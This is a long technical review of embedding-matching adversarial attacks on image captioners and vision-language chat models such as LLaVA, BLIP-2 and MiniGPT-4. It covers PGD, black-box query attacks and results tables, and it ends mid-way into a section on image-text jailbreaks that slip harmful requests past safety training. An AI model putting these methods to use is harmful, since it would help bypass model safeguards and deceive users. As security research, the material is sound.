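# Embedding-matching attacks on image captioning and vision-language chat models

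## How a chat model reads an image, and what it means to match an embedding

An embedding-matching attack alters an image slightly so that a neural network represents it as it would represent another image, or a piece of text, that the attacker chose. A person notices little or no change. The attack targets a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into one or more vectors, called its embedding. Many vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and write text, process the image with such an encoder first, including LLaVA, BLIP-2 and Flamingo. When the attack works, someone uploads what looks like a photograph of a cat and the model describes a racing car, or answers a question about a subject that no person can see in the picture.

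The method dates from 2015, when researchers tried it on image classifiers. It carries over to these newer chat models because of how they process an image before replying. LLaVA is the simplest model in which to follow that process.

### One image through LLaVA

In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues built LLaVA from two existing networks, the vision encoder of CLIP (OpenAI's pair of encoders for images and text) and Vicuna, an open language model tuned for chat. A connector joins the two, and in the first LLaVA it was a single matrix. LLaVA-1.5, built by largely the same group, has a higher-resolution CLIP encoder and a two-layer network as its connector (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023).

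LLaVA-1.5's software crops the photograph of the cat to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels. Each pixel has a red, green and blue value, so the encoder receives 338,688 numbers. The encoder divides the square into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, 24 across and 24 down, for a total of 576, the number given in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024). Each patch becomes a vector, and the vectors pass through a series of transformer layers, 24 of them according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). In every layer the vectors exchange information, so the vector for a patch of ear also comes to reflect the head around it.

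Each square becomes one patch token of 1,024 numbers. The connector maps every patch token to a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors, which is 5,120 numbers in the version *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. These 576 converted tokens join the word vectors of the user's question in a single sequence, and the language model continues that sequence one piece of a word at a time.

The language model receives only the encoder's output after conversion, not the image's pixels. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) writes the whole model as y = L(M(f(I)), T), where f is the vision encoder, M the connector, L the language model, I the image and T the text. If two images give the same f(I), then M and L receive identical inputs and cannot tell the images apart. *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) bases its attack on this.

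LLaVA's training makes the attack even easier. Liu and colleagues first trained only the connector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the connector and language model together, on 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning about images. They left the vision encoder's weights unchanged in both stages, so anyone who downloads CLIP has an exact copy of the part of LLaVA that the attack needs.

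The LLaVA-1.5-HD variant splits a larger image into tiles, encodes each tile separately, and adds the features of a shrunken copy of the whole image. A perturbation computed on a single view of the image therefore has to work at two scales.

### The connectors of BLIP-2 and Flamingo

BLIP-2 and Flamingo also place a pretrained encoder in front of a pretrained language model, and they differ from LLaVA mainly in how they connect the two.

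LLaVA's connector keeps every patch token. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a bottleneck, a small querying transformer with 188 million parameters. Its 32 learned query vectors attend to the encoder's output and extract the information useful for producing text. With a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, the bottleneck reduces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers to 32 vectors of 768, about an eleventh as many numbers. A final linear layer widens the 32 vectors to match the language model's input size, and they go in before the text.

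DeepMind's *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) keeps the visual tokens out of the text sequence. It condenses the encoder's output to 64 tokens and inserts new cross-attention layers between the language model's existing layers. In the new layers, queries from the text positions retrieve content from the visual tokens. A gate multiplies each new layer's output by tanh(α), where α starts at zero, so the language model initially behaves exactly as it did before the layers were added. Flamingo's encoder is a convolutional network rather than a vision transformer, but DeepMind trained it with the same kind of objective as CLIP. OpenFlamingo, an open reproduction, can use CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, as it does in *The BLA Benchmark* (2023).

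| Model | Vision encoder | Connector | What the language model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | one linear layer | 256 tokens in the text sequence |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | two-layer network | 576 tokens in the text sequence |
| BLIP-2 | CLIP ViT-L/14 or EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | querying transformer | 32 tokens ahead of the text |
| Flamingo | NFNet-F6 | resampler and gated cross-attention | 64 tokens, read inside the language model's layers |

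In all of these designs the image reaches the language model only by way of the encoder.

### CLIP's summary vector and its patch tokens

CLIP's training determines how it arranges its embeddings, and therefore what counts as a match. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. At each training step, the encoders turned every image and every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs into a vector, and the training loss rewarded them for picking out the true pairs from the roughly 1.07 billion possible pairings in the batch.

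The score for a pairing is the cosine similarity of its two vectors, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite; their lengths play no part. Write s(i, k) for the cosine between image i and text k. The loss for image i is then

−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

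where τ is a learned temperature that sets how sharply the loss separates close scores. Training adds the same term with the roles of image and text exchanged, and so pushes up the cosine of true pairs and pushes down the rest.

The cosine similarity between an image's embedding and a text's embedding stays well below 1 even when the two match well. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports that, with one CLIP encoder, the average was 0.142 between photographs and unrelated sentences, and 0.313 between sentences and images generated from them.

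*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that the loss aims to give similar features to images that suit similar descriptions. But no term in the loss penalises an encoder whose output changes sharply when every pixel shifts by an amount too small to see. During training, Radford and colleagues varied the images only by taking random square crops.

The vector in this loss summarizes the whole image, and LLaVA does not use it. A CLIP vision transformer carries one extra token alongside the patch tokens, which is why BLIP-2 receives 257 vectors for 256 patches. After the last layer, CLIP projects the extra token into the space shared by images and text, producing a summary vector of 768 numbers in ViT-L/14 and 512 in the smaller ViT-B models. LLaVA drops the extra token and uses the patch tokens from layer 23 of 24.

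Liu and colleagues compared the last layer with the second-last on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 90.92% correctly using the second-last layer and 89.96% using the last. They guessed that the last layer represents more global, abstract properties, while the second-last keeps more local detail. BLIP-2 also uses the second-last layer, for a similar small gain.

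So an attacker can match the summary vector closely and still give LLaVA patch tokens quite unlike those of the target. CLIP's last layer forms the summary as a weighted mixture of all the tokens, and many different sets of tokens give the same mixture. But if every token at layer 23 matches, including the extra one, the summary must match too, since CLIP computes it from those tokens. The claim by Shayegani and colleagues that LLaVA cannot distinguish two matched images therefore holds exactly only if the images match on the vectors that LLaVA's connector receives. If only the summaries match, experiments are needed to measure how much carries over to LLaVA.

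### The matching problem and projected gradient descent

Let x be the source image, the harmless-looking one, and t the target image. Let f be the encoder, with whichever of its outputs the attacker has decided to match. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖² subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, usually 8 or 16 on the scale of 0 to 255. Some attacks maximise cosine similarity instead of minimising distance. For vectors of length 1 the two are equivalent, because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine. The target can also be a sentence, which the attacker passes through CLIP's text encoder.

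The usual solver is projected gradient descent, or PGD, a loop of three operations:

1. Gradient: run the current image through the encoder, measure the distance to the target embedding, and work backwards through the network to find, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would shrink that distance.
2. Step: move every pixel value by a small fixed amount α in the helpful direction.
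3. Clip: wherever a value has strayed more than ε from its original, set it back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 255.

With ε = 8 and α = 1, a pixel value that began at 120 can wander for hundreds of rounds but always ends between 112 and 128. The step uses only the sign of the gradient, because the budget caps each value separately and a pixel value with a small influence may move as far as one with a large influence. In symbols, one round is

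x′ ← clip(x′ − α · sign(∇L))

where x′ is the current image and L the distance. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it with a plus sign, since they wanted to raise a classifier's error rather than lower a distance.

They also gave a reason to trust such a simple loop. When they started it from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were very close together. From this they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so applying the conjecture to the embeddings of large encoders is an extrapolation. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), a study of open vision-language models, still treats PGD as the standard attack for testing defences.

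### Why unlike images can share an embedding

The problem has good solutions partly because an image has far more values than its embedding. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, while CLIP's summary vector has several hundred. A smooth map from so many values to so few must send large sets of inputs to the same output.

*Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) analyzes ImageBind, a model that embeds images, text and other kinds of data in one space and whose image encoder comes from an open version of CLIP. Its embedding has 1,024 numbers. Near a given image x, the encoder is roughly linear, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each embedding number changes with each pixel value. J has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns, so at least 149,504 independent directions in pixel space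 leave the embedding unchanged to first order. Moving along these directions can change an image's pixels a lot while keeping its embedding the same.

Many images share an embedding, but for one of them to lie within a few pixel values of a particular cat picture, the encoder must also be very sensitive to changes in some directions. Salman and colleagues also measured this sensitivity. The embedding moved about 100 times as fast along the directions their gradient procedure follows as along random directions, and about 10,000 times as fast as along directions in which the linear approximation predicts no movement.

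The researchers used plain gradient descent on the squared distance to match the embeddings of chosen targets, which took about 3,000 to 25,000 steps, depending on the step size. They had to multiply the pixel changes by 50 to make them visible in print. ImageBind, used unmodified as a classifier, then labelled near-identical pictures of cats as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. It also gave images of a church, golf carts, a cauliflower and a strawberry the label of their shared target, a photograph of a boy holding a fish. *Unaligning Everything* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, states the general rule that a model treats every image that shares a strawberry's representation as a strawberry.

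The paper supports its claims mostly with examples. Salman and colleagues report success on every image they tried, but they plot the Jacobian's singular values only for individual images. Their downstream test uses a classifier that takes the summary vector as input, and it doesn't involve a chat model.

A toy calculation shows where the sensitivity comes from. Suppose one number in the embedding were a plain weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values, on a scale of 0 to 1, and every weight had size 0.001, some positive and some negative. The attacker changes each value by 8/255, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every change now pushes the sum the same way, and the total is

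150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

If the signs of the changes are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical movement grows only with the square root of the number of pixel values:

√150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012

Both changes are the same size at every pixel, but one has 388 times the effect of the other. The formula behind the first figure, budget times average weight times number of inputs, comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which also points out that random noise often has essentially no effect. Salman and colleagues measured a hundredfold gap in a real encoder, which is of the same general order.

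*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) disputes this explanation. It argues that the ordinary value of the weighted sum also grows with the number of pixels, so the attacker's change stays a constant fraction of it and large images are no more vulnerable than small ones. How much this weakens the toy example depends on how the weights relate to the picture. If all the weights were positive, a mid-grey image would give a sum of about 75, and a shift of 4.7 would be minor. If their signs were unrelated to the picture, the sum would typically be about 0.2, far smaller than the shift.

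The 2016 paper tested its point on linear classifiers of digits at two image sizes. Larger experiments have since supported the original view. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) varied resolution on purpose-built image datasets and found that vulnerability grew with it. On one dataset, the mean squared change needed to force a chosen class fell about 26-fold between the lowest resolution and the highest.

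The counting argument does not extend to the patch tokens. LLaVA-1.5's input image has 338,688 pixel values, but its connector receives more numbers than that, 576 × 1,024 = 589,824. Nothing guarantees that a second image exists with the same full set of patch tokens, let alone one within the perturbation budget. An attacker who targets the patch tokens LLaVA actually uses can expect only an approximate match, and depends on the language model responding to it as it would to the target. In BLIP-2, the counting argument applies again after the connector, which outputs only 24,576 numbers.

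### Access, goals and transfer

Studies of these attacks specify what the attacker knows and wants, and Zhao and colleagues define the terms for vision-language models. An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of a model, including its weights, and so can compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access knows less, and often can only submit an image and read the reply. This attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, an open model such as CLIP, and then try the image on the victim, the model they want to fool. If the image also fools the victim, the attack has transferred.

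An untargeted attack succeeds when the victim model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the answer fits what the attacker chose in advance. Embedding matching is targeted by construction. Its untargeted counterpart pushes f(x + δ) away from f(x) without aiming for a particular embedding. Targeted attacks are harder by a limited margin. In the 2026 experiments on resolution, they needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of untargeted attacks at the lowest resolution and 2.3 times at the highest, on the same dataset.

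An attacker can have white-box access to only part of a model. With LLaVA, for example, an attacker who has the weights of CLIP but not of the language model has white-box access to the image encoder and black-box access to the rest. This is enough for an encoder-only attack, but an end-to-end attack also needs gradients through the language model.

Zhang and colleagues give two conditions for an encoder-only attack to succeed. The perturbation must change the output of the victim's encoder, which may differ from the surrogate in patch size or training data. That change must then pass through the connector and the language model and alter the text. When the surrogate and victim share an encoder, only the first condition is guaranteed.

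Their comparison of attention maps suggests why. They took the 20% of patches that mattered most to a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder and the 20% that mattered most to LLaVA-1.5 as it generated text, then divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. The average was 0.112, while two random sets of that size would score about 0.111. This low overlap matters a good deal when an attack matches the patch tokens only partially, because the patches it gets right may not be the ones that decide the answer. It would not matter if the match were perfect, since the language model's input would be the same whichever patches it drew on.

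## From copied features to the first attacks on chat models, 2015 to May 2023

Early attacks on image classifiers mostly changed a photograph until the network gave it a wrong label. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, instead altered a photograph until the network's internal features for it came close to its features for another photograph. This caused the network to mislabel the altered photograph, even though the calculation did not use labels.

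### Copying features inside a classifier

A classifier passes an image through a stack of layers, and each layer produces its own set of numbers. Sabour and colleagues picked a layer k and solved

minimise ‖φₖ(I) − φₖ(Iₜ)‖² subject to |I − Iₛ| ≤ δ at every pixel value

where φₖ(I) is the output of layer k for image I, Iₛ is the source image and Iₜ the target image, which they called the guide. This is the matching problem of the previous section, with a classifier's hidden layer as the encoder and δ as the name of the budget. They usually set the budget to 10 on the scale of 0 to 255. As the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, they adapted an existing attack on labels and changed what it optimises.

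Most of their tests used layer FC7 of Caffenet, a standard classifier at the time. FC7 comes just before the class scores and outputs 4,096 numbers. For 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, Caffenet gave the altered image the target's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's. On five other networks, the altered image got the target's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

With a budget of 10, the average distance between the altered image's FC7 features and the target's fell to 12% of its starting value. For 71% of pairs, the altered image and the target had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images of that class. A filter that looks for unusual feature vectors would have flagged few of the altered images, because their features resembled those of ordinary photographs.

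Layers nearer the input were harder to copy. Caffenet's second convolutional layer outputs 186,624 numbers, more than the 154,587 values of the input image, and the same budget cut the distance there only to 66%. This fits the counting argument about LLaVA's patch tokens, where the encoder also outputs more numbers than it takes in. But the count can't be the whole explanation, because a later layer with only 43,264 numbers was just as hard to match. Sabour and colleagues found no simple relation between a layer's size and how close the copy came.

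They also ran two experiments on why the attack works. In one, they replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image and solved that easier problem. The resulting images kept at least 80% of the original distance to the target, while the full method, given a large enough budget, removed half or more of it at every layer they compared. So the near-linear sensitivity described by Goodfellow and colleagues may explain why features move easily, but it doesn't explain how an attacker can steer them to one particular point, which requires recomputing the gradient many times.

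The other experiment used Caffenet with random weights. With random orthonormal weights the distance at FC7 still fell to 12%, the same as in the trained network, and with ordinary random weights it fell to 26%. The attack therefore works almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, which suggests that at least part of the weakness comes from the architecture.

The method had limits that matter for later attacks. When Sabour and colleagues showed the altered images to a network other than the one they had attacked, it misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually not as the target's class, so the targeted effect was mostly limited to the network whose gradients they had used. Handwritten digits and low-resolution images sometimes had to be changed so much that traces of the target became visible. On a Caffenet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, the search at FC7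 often stopped far from the target.

### Two ways into a captioning model

By 2017 the common design for image captioning used a convolutional network to extract features from the image and a recurrent network to write a sentence from them, one word at a time. An attacker could choose changes to the image by their effect on the sentence, or only by their effect on the features, which would in turn change the sentence.

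Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, worked backwards from the sentence. Their victim was Show-and-Tell, a captioning model with the classifier Inception-v3 as its encoder, and they had access to all of it. They solved

minimise c · loss(I + δ) + ‖δ‖²

which has no fixed budget. The constant c sets how much the caption matters compared with the size of the change. They raised it tenfold at a time until the attack worked, then searched for a smaller value that still did.

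For the loss, let zₜ(k) be the model's score for word k at position t, and Sₜ the word the attacker wants there. The loss is

Σₜ max{ −κ, maxₖ≠Sₜ zₜ(k) − zₜ(Sₜ) }

Each term compares the target word with the highest-scoring alternative. The term is positive while the alternative scores higher, and it stops falling once the target word leads by the margin κ. That position then contributes no gradient, so further optimisation is driven only by the words that have not yet reached the margin.

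Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions. The target for each was the caption the model had generated for another random photograph. The model wrote the target caption word for word in 95.8% of cases, after about 38 seconds of computation per image. A looser version, which required only one to three chosen keywords, succeeded in 96% to 97.5% of cases. Every target was a sentence the model had already produced, so these figures don't measure how well the attack works with arbitrary sentences.

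Their most useful result for embedding matching came from applying two standard classifier attacks to Inception-v3 alone, using 800 ImageNet photographs. Both attacks made the classifier output the chosen label every time. But when Show-and-Tell captioned the resulting images, only 22.4% of its captions for one attack and 34.5% for the other contained the chosen word or one of its broader categories, such as "food" for broccoli.

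Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, gave the reason: the language model takes its input from a hidden layer of the image encoder and never uses the class scores. Many feature vectors lead to the label "broccoli", and most of them needn't resemble the features of any real picture of broccoli. So they attacked the hidden layer, minimising the squared distance between the features of the altered image and those of a target image. This loss used no caption and no part of the language model. They trained a generator network to output the perturbation instead of optimising each image separately.

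An exact match meant that the captioner wrote the same sentence for the altered image as for the target. In the paper's results table, the exact-match rate on Show-and-Tell rises from 31.9% at the smallest budget, about 6 on the scale of 0 to 255, to 64.1% at the largest, about 38. On Show-Attend-and-Tell, a captioner that consults the image features at every word, it rises from 39.3% to 66.7%. However, this second pair of figures appears as the Show-and-Tell result in the paper's text and in a comparison with Chen and colleagues' classifier attacks. Even 64.1% is nearly twice the 34.5% reached by the better classifier attack, which needed to match only a single word rather than a whole sentence.

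Aafaq and colleagues also reported higher rates, 71.3% to 90.1% on Show-and-Tell, under a softer criterion. They accepted any caption that scored above 0.15 against the target's caption on METEOR, a measure of word overlap that allows for synonyms. A caption can pass this threshold with a score closer to that of two unrelated captions than to that of two captions for the same photograph. Chen and colleagues had measured a METEOR score of 0.300 between two captioning models' descriptions of the same photograph, and 0.110 between the captions of a photograph before and after a strong attack, which should have little in common.

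The end-to-end attack reproduced a chosen caption on Show-and-Tell in 95.8% of cases, and the encoder-only attack did so in 64.1% at best. The two studies used different images, optimisers and perturbation sizes, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much success the attacker loses by ignoring the language model. The advantage of the encoder-only attack is that the same altered image should work on any captioner with the same encoder.

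Adversarial images optimized end to end could also transfer, but Chen and colleagues needed perturbations about ten times as large as in their main experiment. When they gave these images to Show-Attend-and-Tell, its captions scored up to 0.232 in METEOR against the targets, not far below the 0.300 that the two models' captions scored against each other on clean images. Both captioners used Inception-v3 encoders and were trained on COCO, which makes this a fairly easy case of transfer.

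### Three objectives against chat models

In May 2023, Zhao and colleagues studied the problem in the new vision-language models. Their attacker has only black-box access to the victim model. The attacker picks a sentence, such as "A sea otter with a pearl earring", and wants the model to describe an unrelated picture with it.

Write x for the source image, c for the target sentence and ε for the budget. Let f be the image encoder and g the text encoder of an open model such as CLIP, both scaled to give vectors of length 1, so that a dot product is a cosine similarity. The simplest objective matches the image directly to the text:

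maximise f(x + δ) · g(c)

The second objective takes a detour. A text-to-image model h, such as Stable Diffusion, draws a picture of the sentence, and the attacker matches the embedding of that picture:

maximise f(x + δ) · f(h(c))

Both run entirely on the attacker's own computer. The third objective uses the victim. If p(x + δ, q) is the victim's answer to the altered image and a question q, the attacker compares that answer with the target sentence:

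maximise g(p(x + δ, q)) · g(c)

The budget ε applies to all three methods, which Zhao and colleagues abbreviate as MF-it (matching features between image and text), MF-ii (image and image) and MF-tt (text and text). The full attack runs image matching first and then refines the result with queries. In an example from Zhao and colleagues' slides, the model's description changes from a colourful painting of a cat to a painting of a sea otter in a colourful hoodie. The new description includes the target's animal but not its earring.

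### Estimating a gradient from answers

The third objective cannot use ordinary gradients, because the attacker can't see inside the victim. Zhao and colleagues estimated them from random trials. Call the current image x′ and the similarity between its answer and the target sentence s(x′). The attacker adds small random noise to the image, asks the question again, and notes whether the answer moved closer to the target. After N such trials the estimate is

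∇s(x′) ≈ (1/Nσ) Σₙ [ s(x′ + σuₙ) − s(x′) ] uₙ

where each uₙ is a random pattern as large as the image and σ sets its strength. A pattern that improved the answer enters the sum with a positive weight, and one that made it worse enters with a negative weight. The noise can't be too faint, since the victim returns words and not scores: if the wording stays the same, the difference is zero and the trial was wasted.

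The estimate is crude. If s were a smooth, nearly linear function of D pixel values, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient would be about

√(N / (N + D))

With N = 100 trials and the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image, this comes to 0.026, so a step along the estimate would gain about 2.6% of what an equally long step along the true gradient would gain. A step along a single random pattern would gain about a tenth of that. This is a good reason to begin with image matching, which uses the surrogate's exact gradients and needs no queries.

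### The experiment

The source images came from the ImageNet validation set, and each was assigned a random COCO caption as its target. Stable Diffusion generated the target images. The perturbation budget was ε = 8, and image matching and text matching each ran for 100 steps of projected gradient descent. The query stage took eight more steps with 100 queries per estimate, or roughly 800 per image, and the final image had to stay within 8 of the original.

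Zhao and colleagues attacked six models. BLIP, BLIP-2 and Img2Prompt are related systems for captioning images and answering questions about them. UniDiffuser generates images from text and text from images. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 are chat models that both use the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna as their language model. The researchers asked each model that needs a text prompt the same plain question about the image's content.

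They scored an attack by embedding the model's answer and the target sentence with a CLIP text encoder and taking the cosine similarity, the same quantity that the query stage maximises. They averaged this similarity over five CLIP encoders. The resulting CLIP score needs no human judges, so it is practical for large experiments. *Chain of Attack* (2025) credits them with proposing it for automatic evaluation but argues that robustness tests need more practical scenarios and measures.

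### Why unrelated sentences score 0.4

In this experiment, a score of 0.4 means failure rather than partial success. The average score was between 0.388 and 0.461 even when the victims described the unaltered images, and those descriptions had nothing to do with the randomly chosen target sentences.

A plausible reason is that CLIP's training loss compares images with texts but never texts with each other. Suppose every text embedding contained the same component m, plus a part specific to its content. For any given image, m would add the same amount to every caption's score, and that amount would cancel out of the loss for picking the right caption. Training would therefore do little to remove m. If the specific parts of two unrelated sentences are roughly perpendicular, the cosine between the sentences is about ‖m‖², so a floor of 0.4 would mean that m makes up 40% of each vector's squared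 length. Some of the similarity may also be genuine, since captions and answers are both short descriptions of scenes.

This scale doesn't apply to comparisons between images and texts. CLIP places the two in separate regions, which is known as the modality gap. A sentence scored only 0.313 on average against a picture generated from it, so two unrelated sentences are closer together in CLIP's space than a sentence and its illustration.

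The floor also depends on the encoder. BLIP's answers to unaltered images scored 0.499 with the ViT-B/32 text encoder and 0.344 with the larger ViT-L/14. CLIP scores from different studies can be compared only if the studies used the same encoder, and each score has to be read against its clean baseline.

### Results against that floor

The table gives the average scores. An answer identical to the target scores 1, and the last two columns show what share of the distance from the model's floor to 1 each result covers.

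| Victim | Unaltered image | Text matching | Image matching | Image matching, then queries | Share of distance, image matching | Share of distance, with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 | 55% | 72% |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 | 50% | 57% |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 | 3% | 61% |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 17% | 34% |
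| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 | 2% | 25% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 | 18% | 34% |

Image matching clearly works on BLIP and UniDiffuser, has a moderate effect on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, and has almost no effect on LLaVA or Img2Prompt. BLIP's score of 0.755 is 0.305 above its baseline, while LLaVA's 0.400 is only 0.012 above its own. Both baselines are well above zero, so the raw scores make the attack on LLaVA look more effective than it was.

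Two comparisons suggest that the vision components determine whether the attack carries over. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 have language models of the same size but process images differently, and the attack moved MiniGPT-4 almost nine times as far, so language model size can't explain the difference. MiniGPT-4 takes its vision encoder and querying transformer from BLIP-2, and the two models have nearly the same results in the table despite their different language models.

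There is little record of which surrogate produced the images for which victim. The paper tests CLIP, BLIP and ALBEF as surrogates with full access. The caption of its transfer results identifies the surrogates only as pretrained encoders such as CLIP and does not pair them with victims. The slides show the attack with CLIP's ViT-B/32, again as an example. The instructions that Zhao and colleagues published with their code have separate tools for the BLIP family and for UniDiffuser, but no list of pairs.

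This matters most for BLIP, which is both a surrogate and a victim. If its images came from BLIP's own encoder, then 0.755 measures an attack with white-box access to the encoder and shouldn't count as evidence of transfer. LLaVA's result may have the opposite problem. If its images were optimised to match the summary vector of ViT-B/32, they targeted neither LLaVA's own encoder, ViT-L/14, nor the patch tokens that LLaVA takes from it. The 0.400 would then be weak evidence of how well an attack using LLaVA's own encoder would work.

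In their slides, Zhao and colleagues give the target pictures as another reason for the ceiling on image matching. Stable Diffusion may draw a sentence badly, but pictures made in the same way brought BLIP's score to 0.755, so poor pictures can't explain why LLaVA's score stayed at its floor.

Queries raised the CLIP score for every victim model, most of all where image matching had failed. Img2Prompt rose from 0.476 to 0.791 and LLaVA from 0.400 to 0.542. These gains should be discounted slightly, because the query stage optimises the similarity of text embeddings, which the CLIP score also measures. An answer could drift towards wording that a text encoder favours without describing the target any better. If this had happened with one particular encoder, the gain should have appeared mainly in that encoder's score. LLaVA gained between 0.119 and 0.156 on all five encoders, which suggests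 the effect is real, though all five belong to the CLIP family and may share weaknesses.

The paper's abstract reports a high success rate for targeted responses, and its text states that the altered image "consistently deceives BLIP-2". The table gives only averages of a continuous score, with no threshold for success, so they don't show whether the attack fully succeeded on a few images or slightly shifted many answers. As a rough illustration, suppose that every successful answer scored 0.8 and every failure stayed at the floor. LLaVA's average would then correspond to success on about 3% of images after image matching and 37% after queries, and MiniGPT-4's to 27% and 51%. Those rates are worrying for an attack made without access to the model, but "consistently" is too strong for them. BLIP, at 0.846, fits the description better than any of the chat models.

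### The perturbation itself

To look for signs of the target in the perturbation, Zhao and colleagues magnified its pixel values tenfold and had UniDiffuser caption the result. Neither the magnified image nor the caption showed anything connected with the target sentence. Sabour and colleagues had reported the same about their difference images eight years earlier.

They also varied the budget ε from 2 to 64, with UniDiffuser as the victim. Larger budgets steadily degraded the image. In the example on their slides, LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, rose from 0.013 at ε = 2 to 0.054 at 8 and 0.158 at 64. The answers stopped getting much closer to the target, so they settled on 8. When they divided a total budget of 8 between the two stages, image matching and queries, the combination did better than either stage alone.

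The researchers used GradCAM to highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the victim model's output. When they asked Img2Prompt what the bear was playing in the original photograph of a teddy bear with a skateboard, GradCAM highlighted the skateboard. For the same question about the altered photograph, it highlighted irrelevant background. When they replaced the question with the target sentence about a black and white bird, the highlighted regions resembled those in the generated picture of the bird. These results are consistent with the model treating the altered image as the target, but they come from a few examples and a method that, as the researchers acknowledge, has known weaknesses.

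The perturbations were somewhat fragile. As Zhao and colleagues added more random noise to an altered image, the perturbation gradually lost its effect. Their slides also include two failed attacks in which the model correctly described the original picture.

### Matching a picture works better than matching the text

Matching the target text directly, the more obvious method because CLIP can embed sentences, did worse than matching a generated picture on all six victims. The difference was large for BLIP (0.483 against 0.755), modest for UniDiffuser (0.656 against 0.700) and negligible for LLaVA, where neither method worked. The text-matching scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical to three decimals on all five encoders, which is so unlikely for two different models that one set looks like a mistake. Correcting it would probably not change which method did better overall, since text matching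 also did worse on the other four victims.

With full access to a surrogate model (CLIP, BLIP or ALBEF), text matching raised the similarity between the altered image and the target sentence, as image matching did. It worked less well when the altered image was given to another model. Zhao and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the optimiser had found a solution specific to one encoder.

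The modality gap suggests how that could happen. A text embedding lies in a region where real photographs don't normally end up, so moving an image's embedding towards it means exploiting quirks of that particular encoder. The embedding of a generated picture lies among those of other pictures. A second encoder has also learned to recognise sea otters, so a change that makes an image more otter-like to one encoder is more likely to work on the other. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the results in the table don't distinguish it from other kinds of overfitting.

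In later work, *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement*, Huang, Luo and colleagues describe generated pictures as the dominant kind of target in transfer attacks and report that they consistently outperform text alone. Later work has also found that these pictures contain details missing from the target text. A picture of a sea otter, for example, has to show some water, light and background even if the text mentions only the otter. The attack copies those features too, which uses up part of a very small perturbation budget.

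## Jailbreaks split between text and image, July 2023 onward

The attacks on captioning made a model describe the wrong thing. In July 2023, two months after Zhao and colleagues' paper, Shayegani and colleagues tried to use embedding matching for a more serious purpose, to create a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to write something its safety training should have prevented.

The attack splits a harmful request into a vague text prompt, such as an instruction to do something with "the objects in the image", and an image that supplies the subject. The prompt contains little that would trigger a refusal in a model trained to reject the full typed request, and the subject reaches the model as image tokens, which text-only safety training never covered.

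Shayegani and colleagues call the attack compositional because each image works with many prompts and each prompt with many images. They also made one image whose target combined drugs, weapons and sexual content. This image succeeded in 80% to 91% of trials on LLaVA, and the model tended to pick out whichever subject suited the prompt.

This encoder-only attack needs the vision encoder's weights but not the language model's. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) call this grey-box access in their survey, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*. For models that take images and text as input and produce text, they list two grey-box attacks and eight that optimise the image through the whole model.

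### Four targets and one loss

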